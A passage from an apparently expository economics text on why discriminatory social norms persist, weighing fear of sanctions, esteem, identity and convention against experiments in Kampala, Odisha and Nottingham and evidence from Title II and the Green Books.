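Social psychologists call this state pluralistic ignorance. Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, define it as people mistakenly believing they are in the minority. They cite a 1975 study by Hubert O'Gorman as evidence that pluralistic ignorance can lead people to support racial segregation even when a majority opposes it. The landlords who underestimated each other's willingness to rent to unmarried couples made a similar mistake. Correcting such beliefs can change behaviour, as a field experiment on attitudes to women's work in Saudi Arabia showed. In a 1998 study of student drinking by Christine Schroeder and Deborah Prentice, undergraduates who learned what their classmates really preferred drank about 40 percent less than those who were told only about health risks.

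Misjudgement can also weaken a norm. Patel and Cartwright consider observers who take behaviour at face value, assuming that a person who works nine hours wants to work nine hours. Leaving slightly early then suggests only a slightly lower ideal, so it no longer causes a sudden loss of esteem. In their example, workers put a weight of 0.1 on the opinions of sophisticated observers and 0.4 on those of the others. Workers with ideals from 7 to 13 pool at ten hours if everyone draws the correct conclusions, but nobody pools if the second group takes behaviour at face value. Such observers also make norms far from the admired ideal harder to sustain, because they fully esteem anyone who does what people admire.

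So the effect of people's mistakes on the norm depends on what they are wrong about. A shopkeeper who overestimates her neighbours' support for discrimination has more reason to conform. But if those neighbours take small acts at face value, she can serve outsiders a little sooner without appearing disloyal, and the norm may gradually weaken.

Duffy and Lafky ran a laboratory experiment on how long a norm lasts after it loses support. In each period, the members of a group chose publicly between X and Y. A player earned more when more people made the same choice as she did, and earned extra if her choice matched her assigned preference. At first everyone preferred X. Then, one player at a time, their preferences changed permanently to Y.

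A made-up example shows how a group might get stuck. Suppose that in a group of ten, a player earns 0.3 for each person, herself included, who makes the same choice as she does if she prefers that choice, and 0.2 if she does not. When everyone chooses X but privately prefers Y, each earns 2. Anyone who switches alone earns 0.3, but if they all switched together, each would earn 3. A player gains by switching only if at least four others have already switched.

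Most of the real groups moved from X to Y, but late and not unanimously. When the rewards for conformity were larger, the change started later but then went faster and with less disagreement. When the rewards were large, a few groups kept choosing X even after every member had come to prefer Y.

Duffy and Lafky also tested whether uncertainty about others' preferences mattered. Preferences changed on a known schedule in some groups and at random in others. The random groups switched later, but mainly because their preferences changed later. A norm can therefore persist after it has lost support, even when people have a good idea of what others want, because nobody wants to move first. But Duffy and Lafky report that a similar experiment by David Smerdon and colleagues found bad norms more persistent when people were unsure what others preferred and the social rewards were strong. Both experiments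 rewarded conformity with money, so they show how norms persist but not whether people draw the inferences in Bernheim's model.

### Keeping the rule when nobody is watching

A shopkeeper who fears only her neighbours' opinion would serve an outsider promptly if she were sure nobody would find out. In *Economics and Identity*, Akerlof and Kranton (2000) model people who might not, because their sense of self enters their utility directly. In the model, society divides people into categories, such as men and women, and prescribes how each should behave. A person who breaks the prescriptions for her own category is worse off. Akerlof and Kranton apply the model to gender discrimination at work, as well as to poverty and the division of housework.

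If breaking the rule lowers the shopkeeper's self-respect by 0.25 but doesn't lower her neighbours' esteem for her, she conforms whenever her ideal is between 0.5 and 1.5, the same range as before. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when her conduct is hidden, which is why economists compare public choices with private ones. In practice both pressures may operate together. In the identity model, as Duffy and Lafky describe it, people also punish members of their own group who break the rules, because a rule-breaker threatens the other members' identity.

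The theory explains behaviour by assuming that people want to obey their group's norms. When it first appeared, critics asked where the groups and norms come from and how anyone could identify them in data. Kranton (2016), in *Identity Economics 2016*, recalls that she and Akerlof first answered by pointing to research outside economics.

By 2016 she had a fuller reply. A model can take norms as given in the short run, when a person is deciding how hard to work at a particular firm, and still allow people to change them in the long run. She cites research showing how this happens. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that Germans with more exposure to the Nazi school curriculum were more likely to hold antisemitic opinions as adults. Another study looked at the parts of Eastern Europe where the Russian Empire had required Jews to live and restricted their occupations. Hardly any Jews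 live there now, but people in those regions are still less likely to run businesses, and less supportive of market reforms, than people just outside them. The study's explanation is that non-Jews came to see trade as a Jewish occupation and avoided it.

These studies explain where particular norms came from, but not why people care about them. To explain why they care, Kranton turns to theories in which people want esteem and a consistent view of themselves. In one, by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people are unsure what sort of person they are and learn it from their own actions. This brings identity economics closer to Bernheim's account, because people are among the observers of their own behaviour. Kranton accepts that many kinds of behaviour could bring people esteem, and that which ones do depends on the social context. The theory can therefore explain a discriminatory norm in a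 known setting, but could not have predicted it without information about that setting.

Bernheim's model is open to a similar criticism, because he assumes which type people admire. Gillen (2015), in *A note on endogenous norms in a theory of conformity*, lets the norm determine this, so that people want to resemble whoever sets the norm. Several groups of conformists can then exist, each with its own norm. This still doesn't explain why a community would come to admire people who discriminate.

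### Experimental tests

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) provide the most detailed test in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*. Their model is closely related to the 1994 one and assumes that people want others to think them fair. They studied the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Many dictators give away exactly half. A smooth preference for fairness cannot explain this, because a dictator who also liked money would always keep slightly more than half. In the model, the extra money isn't worth it to these dictators because keeping slightly more would make them look much less fair.

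Pooling arises differently than in the 1994 model. Fair-minded dictators give more to stand out from selfish ones, but giving more than half would be unfair, so they stop at an equal split. This model also allows only one norm, whereas the 1994 model allows a range.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the model by giving dictators an excuse. They recruited 120 economics students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and put them in pairs, in which one student, the dictator, divided $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned how much each dictator's partner had received. But with a known probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent, chance decided the division instead of the dictator, and the others could not tell when this had happened. Chance gave the partner either $0 or $20 in half the pairs and either $1 or $19 in the rest. Each dictator made choices at all four probabilities, and the data include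 only choices that dictators made themselves.

Among the 29 pairs in the $1 version, 69 percent of dictators split the money equally when chance played no part, and 3 percent gave $1. When chance decided 75 percent of the time, 34 percent split it equally and 48 percent gave $1. In the $0 version, 57 percent split the money equally when chance played no part, and 30 percent gave nothing. As chance decided more often, equal splits became less common and giving nothing became more common. No dictator in that version gave $1. In both versions, most of the change came as the probability that chance decided rose from 0 to 50 percent, with no significant further change at 75 percent.

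The choice of $1 is the strongest evidence for the theory. A selfish dictator would prefer to give nothing, and a fair one would give $10, so $1 is attractive mainly because chance might have chosen it. The experiment shows that people will pay a little to hide what their choices would reveal about them, but not that they would treat outsiders worse for the same reason.

Other experiments suggest that the wish to be well thought of explains only part of conformity. Zafar (2009), in *An Experimental Investigation of Why Individuals Conform*, used charitable giving to separate concern for one's image from learning what the norm is, and found that both matter. In Goeree and Yariv's *Conformity in the lab*, participants making a decision first had to choose between seeing a private signal that carried real information and seeing the choices of earlier participants who had no such signal, and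 so had nothing useful to pass on. They chose to see the others' choices 34 percent of the time, and followed them in 88 percent of those cases. Goeree and Yariv interpret this as a taste for following others.

People's preferences may also change. In *Preference Endogeneity and Conformity*, Bernheim and Exley distinguish theories in which people adjust their behaviour but keep their private preferences, as in the 1994 model, from theories in which social life changes those preferences. Economists have concentrated on the first kind, but Bernheim and Exley develop one of the second. In *Preference conformism*, Fatas, Hargreaves Heap and Rojo Arjona (2018) designed an experiment to rule out other reasons for behaving alike, and found evidence that people's preferences became more similar. If the same happens with discrimination, a shopkeeper who began serving outsiders last to please her neighbours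 may come to prefer it. Correcting her beliefs about her neighbours would then no longer change how she treats outsiders.

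## Do people discriminate because others are watching?

Comparing public choices with private ones helps to test Akerlof and Kranton's theory and all its rivals. The table shows what each theory predicts for someone who discriminates in front of her own group.

| Reason for discriminating | Nobody else sees the act | Others see it but cannot punish | A single meeting between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
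| **Fear of sanctions** | She stops | She stops | She stops, unless word gets back to people she will deal with later |
| **Wish for esteem** | She stops | She continues | She continues if strangers are watching and she cares what they think |
| **Internalised identity** | She continues | She continues | She continues |
| **Convention** | She continues | She continues | She continues if she expects her partner to follow the convention |

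The predictions for a convention apply only when both people have a choice to make. Someone bargaining over a pie needs to guess what the other person will demand, and onlookers don't affect that guess. The red and blue players in Sydney developed their convention without any onlookers who could punish them. But if one person decides how much to give and the other can only accept it, they have nothing to coordinate, and a convention gives the giver no reason to discriminate.

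Comparing public and private behaviour cannot separate a plain dislike of outsiders, as in Becker's theory, from identity, because both lead to the same predictions. It also can't separate fear of sanctions from the wish for esteem, because both weaken when nobody is watching. To tell these last two apart, an economist has to observe people who are watched by others who cannot punish them.

### The same people in different places

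The oldest evidence comes from people who moved between settings. In the 1950s, Adrian Mayer studied Ramkheri, a village in central India, and observed that villagers kept caste rules at home and relaxed them in the city.

The simplest version of the identity account does not fit this, since a man who would feel polluted by breaking a rule should feel that way anywhere. Fear of sanctions fits well, because few people in the city could report him to his caste. But the other accounts also fit, since he might not care what city people thought of him, or might expect them to follow a different convention. Keeping the rules may also have been harder in the city.

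In R. D. Minard's 1952 study, white miners changed their conduct over a much shorter distance, sitting beside black colleagues on the miners' buses but not on interstate ones. Pęski and Szentes mention a similar observation by Thomas Pettigrew, who found in 1958 that white southern men had different racial attitudes in the army than after they left it.

A miner had an audience on both buses, but the people watching and their expectations changed. On the interstate bus, he may have feared consequences at home or merely disapproving looks from strangers. He may also have thought of himself as a miner in one place and as a white man in the other, in which case a more flexible identity theory would explain the change. Minard's findings can't show which kind of expectation mattered.

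### Givers in Kampala

An experiment can keep the setting the same and change only whether others can identify the person who acts. Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007), in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, did this with 300 people drawn at random from a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda's capital. Each person saw pictures of two other residents on a computer and divided 1,000 shillings, roughly a day's income, among herself and the two of them. In one version, the recipients knew nothing about the giver. In the other, they could see her picture. The researchers took care not to draw attention to ethnicity.

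They also used a related game to separate self-interested givers from the rest. The game had two 500-shilling coins, and nobody could receive both. They classed people as self-interested if they kept a coin for themselves in every round, which 40 percent did. The table shows how many more shillings, on average, people gave to a recipient from their own ethnic group than to one from another group.

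| | Giver hidden | Giver seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested givers** | −10 | +36 |
| **Other givers** | −11 | −19 |

The two figures for hidden givers could easily be due to chance, and the −19 is only weakly significant. The clear result is that self-interested people favoured their own group only when they could be seen. When Habyarimana and colleagues pooled the two versions, they estimated that being seen raised this favouritism by 45 shillings. In the game with two coins, favouritism also appeared only among visible givers, but the difference between visible and hidden givers was not statistically significant.

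Fear of sanctions or the wish for esteem explains this pattern better than identity or dislike, either of which would have affected hidden givers too. A convention cannot explain it, because the recipients had no decision to make.

When others could see their choices, self-interested people gave about 37 shillings more to their own group and about 8 shillings less to outsiders, though the second change is too small to distinguish from zero. They seem to have felt a duty to be generous to their own group, rather than a duty to favor it over outsiders. Outsiders end up with less under either rule. But a duty to be generous to one's own group still allows a giver to be equally generous to everyone, so her group would have no reason to punish her for it.

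The recipients were also the audience in this experiment. A giver may have worried that a disappointed member of her own group might hold the small gift against her if they met. That would be private revenge, whereas Kandori's theory and Akerlof's caste code depend on punishment by people who lost nothing.

A further test by Habyarimana and colleagues helps explain why a giver might worry more about her own group. They gave 148 people the name, photograph and parish of a stranger and offered up to 20,000 shillings for finding that person quickly. Searchers found 43 percent of the strangers from their own ethnic group and 28 percent of those from other groups. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, but it supports the assumption Miguel and Gugerty had to make about Kenyan schools, that people can reach members of their own group more easily. Like Choy's data on credit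 in Nepal, the result concerns relations inside a group and does not show how the group treats a member who deals fairly with outsiders.

The researchers also found that people identified other participants' ethnic group from pictures only about half the time, even when paid for correct answers. A norm of unequal treatment is hard to enforce among strangers if onlookers cannot tell who is an outsider.

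### Refusing another caste's work

Privacy made no difference in an experiment on caste and work in the eastern Indian state of Odisha. For *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2021) offered 630 male labourers in 141 villages one-day jobs that paid 300 rupees for five hours. The men would spend most of that time making paper bags, which has no link to any caste, and 10 to 90 minutes on an extra task, in a space where other workers could not see them.

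Most villagers in a survey associated three of the extra tasks with particular castes: washing clothes with the Dhoba, mending leather shoes with the Mochi and sweeping latrines with the Hadi. Oh paired these with washing farming tools, mending grass mats and sweeping animal sheds, which are similar tasks without such an association. Every man accepted or declined each offer on a list. A random draw then selected one offer, and his answer to it became binding. Refusing could therefore cost him a day's pay at a time of year when men like him were finding only about two days of paid work a week.

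Effort is unlikely to explain why a man would agree to wash tools but not clothes. Men accepted a task linked to their own caste about as often as the task paired with it. They accepted tasks linked to higher castes 23 percentage points less often than the paired tasks, and tasks linked to lower castes 51 points less often.

In some randomly chosen villages, surveyors told the men that all their choices would be discussed openly at a village meeting. In the others, they promised to keep every choice private except each man's willingness to wash farming tools. The gaps were almost the same in both sets of villages.

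To find out how much money it would take to change people's minds, Oh hired another 106 men to make paper bags and, once they had started, offered them bonuses of up to 3,000 rupees, or ten days' wages, to switch tasks for a while. For a task linked to another caste, 43 percent refused the largest bonus even for ten minutes' work, compared with 15 percent for the paired tasks. Most of those who agreed wanted 30 rupees or less. Publicity again made no difference, although this part of the study covered only 12 villages and the men in the public and private groups were not well matched.

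These results favour internalised identity. Oh acknowledges, however, that men who worry about their neighbours may also have strong scruples. Such men would refuse in either condition, so publicity could not change their answers. But it could have changed the answers of men without these scruples. If they had feared their neighbours, more of them would have refused in public and the gaps would have been wider there, so they apparently did not expect a serious penalty.

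The men may not have believed the promise of privacy. The surveyors always knew what they had chosen, and a neighbour might ask them. But a similar promise changed behaviour in another experiment with labourers in Odisha, by Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Nandita Krishnaswamy. Men there were more willing to work for less than the going wage when they thought others would not find out.

Oh's follow-up survey supports her interpretation. Among men who had turned down every offer of a caste-linked task, half gave only identity reasons, such as feeling ashamed or thinking the work was for lower castes. Another quarter gave identity reasons and also mentioned what other people would think, while 7 percent mentioned only what others would think. In a separate survey, people's own disapproval of breaking caste norms closely matched the disapproval they expected from friends and neighbours, whereas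 the landlords had misjudged each other's willingness to rent to unmarried couples. A man who agrees with the rule and correctly believes that his neighbours do too has little reason to behave differently in private.

Social pressure could still have influenced some of the men. Only 67 percent of those who won an offer they had accepted completed the job, and they were more likely to back out if the task was associated with another caste. Oh suggests that some may have understated their aversion at first, while others may have changed their minds after thinking it over or talking to people they knew.

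The experiment is also about the work a man does himself, not how he treats people from other castes. A labourer might refuse to sweep latrines even in private, yet be willing to trade with a latrine sweeper as long as his neighbours didn't know. This may be one reason Mayer's villagers, who relaxed their rules away from home, appear to differ from the men in Odisha. Oh's results also don't show how members of dominant castes would behave, because the Indian government recognises all seven castes in her main experiment as historically disadvantaged.

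### Giving in private when the norm is known

People can also follow a norm in private because they think it is right or are used to it. Barr, Lane and Nosenzo (2017), in *On the social inappropriateness of discrimination*, measured what people thought a norm was and then observed what they did when nobody could identify them. They recruited 240 British and Chinese students at the University of Nottingham. The researchers seated half of them by nationality. The other half drew green or yellow balls from a bag and sat with others who had drawn the same colour.

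Each student divided £16 between one person from her own group and one from the other group. Her own payment did not depend on how she divided the money. No student favoured the other group.

| | Groups by nationality | Groups by ball colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Split the money equally** | 83% | 69% |
| **Gave everything to their own group** | 4% | 13% |
| **Average advantage for their own group** | £1.33 | £3.03 |

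To measure the norm, Barr and colleagues asked students to rate every possible division on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. A student could earn £8 if her rating matched that of a randomly chosen member of her own group, which gave her a reason to report what she thought others would say instead of her own opinion. Giving everything to one's own group was rated as appropriate by 5 percent of students when groups were based on nationality and by 18 percent when they were based on ball colour.

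Students therefore discriminated more where they thought others would find it more acceptable. This pattern also held for individual students. In Barr and colleagues' statistical model, moving a division one step up the four-point scale roughly doubles the odds that a student chooses it over an equally unequal one.

Fear of sanctions and the wish for esteem cannot easily explain why these students discriminated, because their choices were anonymous. A convention cannot explain it either, because the recipients only received money and made no choices for the students to coordinate with. Barr and colleagues interpret the results as support for Akerlof and Kranton's identity theory. But they did not change the norm on its own. Grouping students by ball colour instead of nationality may also have changed how much they enjoyed favouring their own side, as if they were supporting a sports team.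 Most students also thought discrimination was wrong, so the results are mainly evidence of a norm that restrains discrimination, not one that requires it.

Anonymous givers in Kampala showed no favouritism, but nearly a quarter of the anonymous students in Nottingham did. One possible reason is that the Nottingham experiment made the groups obvious, with separate seating and a sign at every computer. It also cost the students nothing to favour their own group, whereas the self-interested givers in Kampala were dividing money they could have kept. Those givers therefore gave more to their own group only when they had something to fear or gain from being seen.

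Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Barr and colleagues compared areas of Scotland by the share of residents who thought there was sometimes good reason to be prejudiced against certain groups. Areas with a larger share had somewhat more reported racist incidents per 100 non-white residents (a correlation of 0.27). This pattern could reflect a local norm, but it could equally reflect residents' own prejudices or differences in how willing victims were to go to the police.

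### Who punishes whom

Fear of sanctions makes sense only if somebody is willing to impose them. Habyarimana and colleagues looked for such people using a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players could keep 1,000 shillings or put them into a joint fund. The researchers increased the fund by half and divided it equally between the players. If both contributed, each ended up with 1,500 shillings. If only one did, he ended up with 750 and the other with 1,750.

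Without the threat of punishment, players contributed 56 percent of the time and were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when their partner belonged to their own ethnic group. The researchers then added a third person, the enforcer, who saw both players' decisions and could pay 500 shillings to take away everything a player had earned in that round. Contributions rose to 62 percent, and players no longer favored partners from their own group.

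Once an enforcer was watching, people cooperated with outsiders about as often as with their own group. Habyarimana and colleagues had expected the threat of punishment to matter more within groups. Players may have already expected members of their own group to hold them to account, and the enforcer made them expect the same with everyone else.

The enforcers punished about a third of the players who kept their money. Among enforcers who were not self-interested, the rate was 58 percent when all three people belonged to the same group and 35 percent otherwise. With controls for ethnic group, the difference was 22 points and only weakly significant. So some people will pay to punish a wrong done to somebody else, as community enforcement requires, and they do so more often within their own group. But the wrong they punished was a failure to cooperate with a fellow member.

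Barr and colleagues describe two studies from 2006, one led by Helen Bernhard and the other by Lorenz Goette. In both, people were generally more willing to punish someone for breaking a norm of sharing or cooperation when the victim belonged to their own group.

In a 2014 experiment, Donna Harris and colleagues tested whether people would pay to punish favouritism. Members of the group that lost out often did, but members of the favoured group and people who belonged to neither mostly did not. A community that tolerates favouritism in this way gives its members no reason to avoid it, but doesn't force it on those who would rather be fair. By contrast, discrimination in Akerlof's village and Pęski and Szentes's market depends on the group turning against members who treat outsiders equally.

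Position in a hierarchy also affects willingness to punish. Hoff, Kshetramade and Fehr (2009), in *Caste and Punishment*, compared people at the top and bottom of the Indian caste system and found that low-caste people were much less willing to punish someone who had broken a norm of cooperation and harmed a member of their own caste. Differences in wealth, education and political participation did not account for this. In the 2011 version, Hoff and colleagues add that people could not have selected their caste, since they were born into it.

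This finding fits poorly with Dal Bó's kingdom, where the serfs keep each other in line by punishing anyone who defies the king. If people at the bottom seldom punish, that form of enforcement is weak, and people higher up must do most of the punishing. But the same reluctance would make it harder for low-caste people to change the norm together. Hoff and colleagues suggest it may limit their ability to sustain collective action and so make them more economically vulnerable. The experiment did not involve a breach of caste rules, so it does not show who would punish someone for eating or trading with the wrong caste.

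### Boycott or disapproval

Where publicity does change behaviour, as in Kampala, it is unclear what people fear. Suppose a shopkeeper would gain 10 by serving an outsider promptly. In one town, she would lose 8 from a boycott and 5 from her neighbours' lower opinion of her. In another, she would lose only 4 from a boycott but 11 from her neighbours' lower opinion.

| Who sees her | Boycott costs 8, disapproval 5 | Boycott costs 4, disapproval 11 |
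|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | Serves him promptly | Serves him promptly |
| **Neighbours who can boycott her** | Makes him wait | Makes him wait |
| **Neighbours who cannot boycott her** | Serves him promptly | Makes him wait |

Comparing public and private conduct would give the same result in both towns, even though only the first town's norm would collapse if boycotts became impossible.

The dictator games in Kampala look like the situation in the bottom row, because the recipients saw the giver and the rules gave them no way to respond. On that reading, the results favour esteem. Habyarimana and colleagues argue instead that people bring habits from daily life into an experiment, so someone used to facing consequences will act as if they could follow, even when the rules exclude them. They cite research by Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith in support, and they may well be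 right. But if people behave as though punishment were possible whenever someone can see them, leaving punishment out of a game does not separate fear of it from the wish to be well thought of. The same problem affects Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment, in which some dictators gave away $1 so that their choice could pass for chance, because the audience was a room full of fellow students.

If publicity had affected people's choices in Oh's experiment, it also could not have shown whether they valued others' esteem for its own sake or feared punishment. Oh uses "social image" for any concern about how others see a person, including both of these, and a village meeting that discussed a person's choices would have raised both.

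An audience of strangers would remove the threat of a boycott, but it might also remove the concern for esteem, because people may not care what strangers think. A better comparison would keep the audience within the person's own group and vary only whether its members do business with her. If she treated outsiders worse in front of her suppliers than in front of equally close acquaintances who never trade with her, the reason would probably be fear of losing business.

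Economists could also study the people who are watching. A shopkeeper's neighbours can think less of her without giving anything up, but if they refuse to buy from her, they may have to pay more elsewhere. An experiment could tell members of a group that one of them had treated an outsider equally, then let each member drop her as a partner at a cost. If they dropped her only when other members could see, they would be acting from the same fear or wish for esteem that was supposed to stop her from treating outsiders equally. If they also dropped her in secret, they would have to dislike what she had done or expect her to be a worse partner.

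The enforcers in Kampala came close to this situation, because they saw some members of their own group cooperate with outsiders and could pay to punish them. They punished about one cooperator in six. Habyarimana and colleagues report only this overall rate, so we don't know whether cooperating with an outsider made punishment more likely.

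## What ends a discriminatory norm: law, markets and corrected beliefs

Each explanation of discrimination implies a different way to end it. If a shopkeeper serves outsiders last because she fears a boycott, someone has to remove the threat. If she is following a convention, enough people have to switch at about the same time. If she wants her neighbours' respect and overestimates how much they care about the norm, it may be enough to tell her what they really think. A shopkeeper who simply dislikes outsiders would stop only if a law required it, and would resume as soon as nobody enforced the law.

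### Taking away the threat

The most direct answer to a boycott is a law that binds every business at once. Suppose a town has five lunch counters, each with 100 white customers a day. Another 50 black customers in the town would eat at a counter if they could. When a counter starts serving everyone, 60 of its white customers move to one that still serves only white people. If no such counter is left, only 4 of them stop eating out.

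| Counters that serve everyone | Black customers each one gains | White customers each one loses | Net change for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 3 | 17 | 60 | −43 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | +6 |

No owner wants to integrate first. Three owners who integrated together would each do even worse than one acting alone, because they would have to share the black customers while white customers could still go elsewhere. Under a law that covers all five owners, each is better off. The law also removes the stigma of complying, since neighbours can't treat where someone eats as a sign of disloyalty when every counter is mixed.

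A restaurant owner loses the same business whether white customers leave because they fear what other white people will think or because they dislike eating beside black people. A general law helps owners in both cases, so we can't tell from its success which motive the customers had.

Another remedy is to hide or blur information about past dealings. In Pęski and Szentes's market, discrimination can sustain itself only if a certain multiple is greater than 1, and it is 4.17 in the earlier illustration. If employers can see a worker's social colour only half the time, a bad colour does half as much damage and the multiple falls to 2.08. Discrimination is still an equilibrium, and white employers who can see that a worker is black in both physical and social colour hire him only about 3 percent of the time. Discrimination becomes impossible once employers can see social colour less than 24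 percent of the time. Blurring may therefore achieve very little until it is nearly complete. It would also make it easier for cheats to hide in communities that use the same gossip to keep traders honest.

Pęski and Szentes suggest subsidising employers who hire workers of a different physical colour. They expect this to weaken the incentive to discriminate, because more people would then have a social colour that differs from their physical one. They add that the taxes needed to pay for the subsidy might discourage production.

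The model's equations cast doubt on the first step. The value of a white social colour does not depend on how many people have one. When only white employers discriminate, it depends on how they treat white workers with a black social colour, whom the subsidy does not cover. In the illustration, a subsidy of 4.10 per black worker would get every black worker hired. But white employers would still refuse white workers with a black social colour, so the fear would remain, and they would turn black workers away again when the subsidy ended. A subsidy that also covered those white workers could be much smaller. If it were above about 0.87, no level of discrimination by white employers could sustain itself, and hiring everyone would still be an equilibrium after the subsidy ended, though a fragile one.

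Better enforcement of contracts could also end segregation, as in the earlier example from Choy's model. The change could be abrupt, because improvements have no effect until courts are good enough to make accepting an outsider worthwhile. A division that people maintain only through their expectations could disappear suddenly even after thousands of years, while Choy expects divisions that rest on different languages or tastes to change slowly if at all.

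### Southern businesses and their white customers

Many owners of hotels, restaurants and shops in the American South kept up segregation because they were afraid of losing white customers, until Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in places open to the public. State law was no longer the main obstacle to integration. *The Regional Economic Impact of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (Wright 2015) points out that most laws requiring segregation had gone by the 1960s, after federal courts repeatedly ruled against them. When activists asked two Nashville department store owners in late 1959 to start serving black people, the owners replied that they would lose more business than they gained.

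Merchants gave way only when segregation became expensive as well. Sit-ins and boycotts cost downtown stores so much that national chains came to see a local agreement as the lesser evil, and by the summer of 1963 merchants in most big southern cities had settled with the protesters. Wright, in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, describes a paradox in which profit-seeking firms had resisted a change that turned out to be very good for business. White customers reacted far more mildly than merchants had feared.

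The owners may have misjudged their customers, but the mild reaction of 1963 doesn't prove that their fears in 1959 were mistaken. They may instead have feared integrating alone, since an owner can lose by doing so yet gain when his rivals integrate too. Merchants who settled over lunch counters usually did so together, which fits this explanation.

The failure of voluntary agreements supports the second explanation. In November 1963, a Justice Department memo reported almost no progress since mid-October. A follow-up described a "curious patchwork pattern" in which theatres and most lunch counters had integrated but restaurants and drive-ins had not. Businesses that had integrated felt cheated, and existing agreements were in danger of collapsing. Atlanta's mayor, Ivan Allen, recalled years of meetings with hotel and restaurant owners in which every agreement fell apart. The national drug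 and variety chains then privately told the administration that partial desegregation could put firms that complied at a disadvantage. Businesses mounted hardly any organised opposition to Title II in the House of Representatives.

Compliance was quick but not automatic. Morrison's, the largest cafeteria chain in the South, announced that it would serve black customers "rather than buck the Federal Government". Resistance was greater in small towns and rural areas that had seen no protests. Civil rights groups tested businesses from the day the law took effect, and the Justice Department brought 93 cases in the first three years. Wright attributes the gains under the Act to the combination of protest, private lawsuits and determined enforcement, which went well beyond what the text of the law seemed to require.

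Later behaviour suggests that the law changed expectations as well as penalties. The legal scholar Joseph Singer has argued that Title II probably doesn't cover many ordinary shops, though most Americans, including law professors, assume it does. If he is right, people follow a rule against discrimination even where Title II doesn't impose one. Fear of a penalty could still play a part, since a shopkeeper who believes the law applies to her will act as if it does.

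### Did white customers fear each other or dislike black customers?

If the customers were prejudiced, Becker's theory explains the owners' behaviour without assuming that anyone feared a sanction from their own group. Some of the best evidence of customer prejudice comes from cinemas in Washington, DC, which segregated by choice until a Supreme Court ruling in 1953 forced them to stop. In *Why Did Firms Practice Segregation?*, Gil and Marion (2022) found that the weekly revenues of Washington cinemas fell after desegregation relative to those of cinemas in other cities. Revenues should have risen if owners had been sacrificing profit to indulge their own prejudice.

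Gil and Marion also looked for signs of prejudice among the owners by studying how long they ran films with black actors in prominent roles. The run lengths were consistent with owners simply pursuing profit. Gil and Marion conclude that discrimination by customers was a main cause of the segregation.

This result is harder to reconcile with a norm than the southern evidence. After the ruling, every cinema in the city had to admit everyone, so going to a mixed one no longer marked a white person as disloyal. Some white people still stayed away, which looks like dislike of mixed audiences. But the ruling applied only in Washington, and cinemas in the surrounding suburbs could remain segregated. White customers could still go there instead, and those who worried about being seen in mixed company still had a reason to avoid the city's cinemas.

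*The Evolution of Access to Public Accommodations in the United States*, by Cook, Jones and colleagues, covers the country as a whole using the Green Books, travel guides that Victor Green, a Harlem postal worker, began publishing in 1936. The guides listed hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and other businesses where black travellers could expect decent treatment. Most of the listings were outside the South, and thousands were in north-eastern states, some of which already had laws against discrimination. Evidently, black travellers there did not take equal service for granted, so a law was not enough to make businesses treat everyone alike.

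Cook and colleagues tested whether businesses became more open when they had fewer white customers to lose. They compared counties that lost different numbers of white men in the Second World War, assuming these losses were unrelated to other local influences on segregation. A 10 percent increase in white deaths was associated with a 0.65 percent increase in the number of non-discriminatory businesses. They then used the deaths to estimate the effect of a larger black share of the population. For the Northeast, Midwest and West, they made a second estimate based on black migration into those regions. The table shows how much the share of businesses open to black customers rose when the black share of the population rose by 10 percent.

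| | Estimate from war deaths | Estimate from migration |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotels** | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| **Restaurants** | 0.6% | 10% |
| **Petrol stations** | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The two estimates for restaurants differ widely, but all six estimates have the same sign and most are small. Cook and colleagues calculate from the figures on war deaths that the country would have needed several world wars before even a quarter of businesses in an area served everyone equally. Demographic change was moving businesses toward equal service, but much too slowly to replace a law.

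They interpret this as evidence of strong preferences among white customers. The data fit a norm equally well, since an owner with fewer white customers has less to fear from a boycott, whatever the customers' reasons for joining it. One letter in the 1948 guide suggests that visibility mattered. A resident of Dickinson, North Dakota, told Green that several local businesses were "glad to provide for Negro customers" but did not want to advertise for them. The owners said that they were not prejudiced themselves but that some of their regular customers were. They were willing to serve black travellers as long as few people knew, which is what we would expect if they feared losing business. The letter does not show whether they were right about their customers.

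The letter also points to a weakness in the data. If some owners who served black people stayed out of the guide, a new listing may only mean that the owner had become less afraid of publicity. Other researchers have noted that the Green Books covered only some of the businesses that served black customers. Jones, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Appendix For Competition and Consumer Discrimination in Public Accommodations*, reply that this matters only if the guides became more or less selective over time in a way related to other hidden influences. Owners also had limited control over the listings, which were free and often came from travellers and postal workers. Still, owners may have become less afraid of publicity in the same counties where white customers became scarcer, in which case the estimates would overstate the change in actual service.

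### More competition, more discrimination

*Competition and Consumer Discrimination* (Jones, Logan and colleagues 2025), by the same four economists, again uses the Green Books, this time to study how competition affects businesses that are afraid of their customers. As the number of black customers grew relative to white ones, businesses became more open to black customers mainly in the least competitive markets, where white customers had few other places to go. Arrow's reasoning predicts the opposite, that competition should reduce discrimination.

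A lunch counter owner with no rivals can serve everyone and lose only the few customers who would rather not eat out at all, but if he has four rivals, he can lose most of his white trade by the next day. Competition reduces the profits of an employer who discriminates out of her own prejudice, but it gives more power to customers who insist on discrimination, whether from dislike or from fear.

Jones and colleagues also collected more than 25,000 prices and found that non-discriminatory businesses charged more than discriminatory ones in the same local market. There were more discriminatory businesses, so they competed harder with each other, which kept their prices down. Black customers had fewer places open to them and paid more. The study's model assumes that some white people disliked consuming alongside black people, so the results cannot be used to test whether they did.

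### The South Carolina mills

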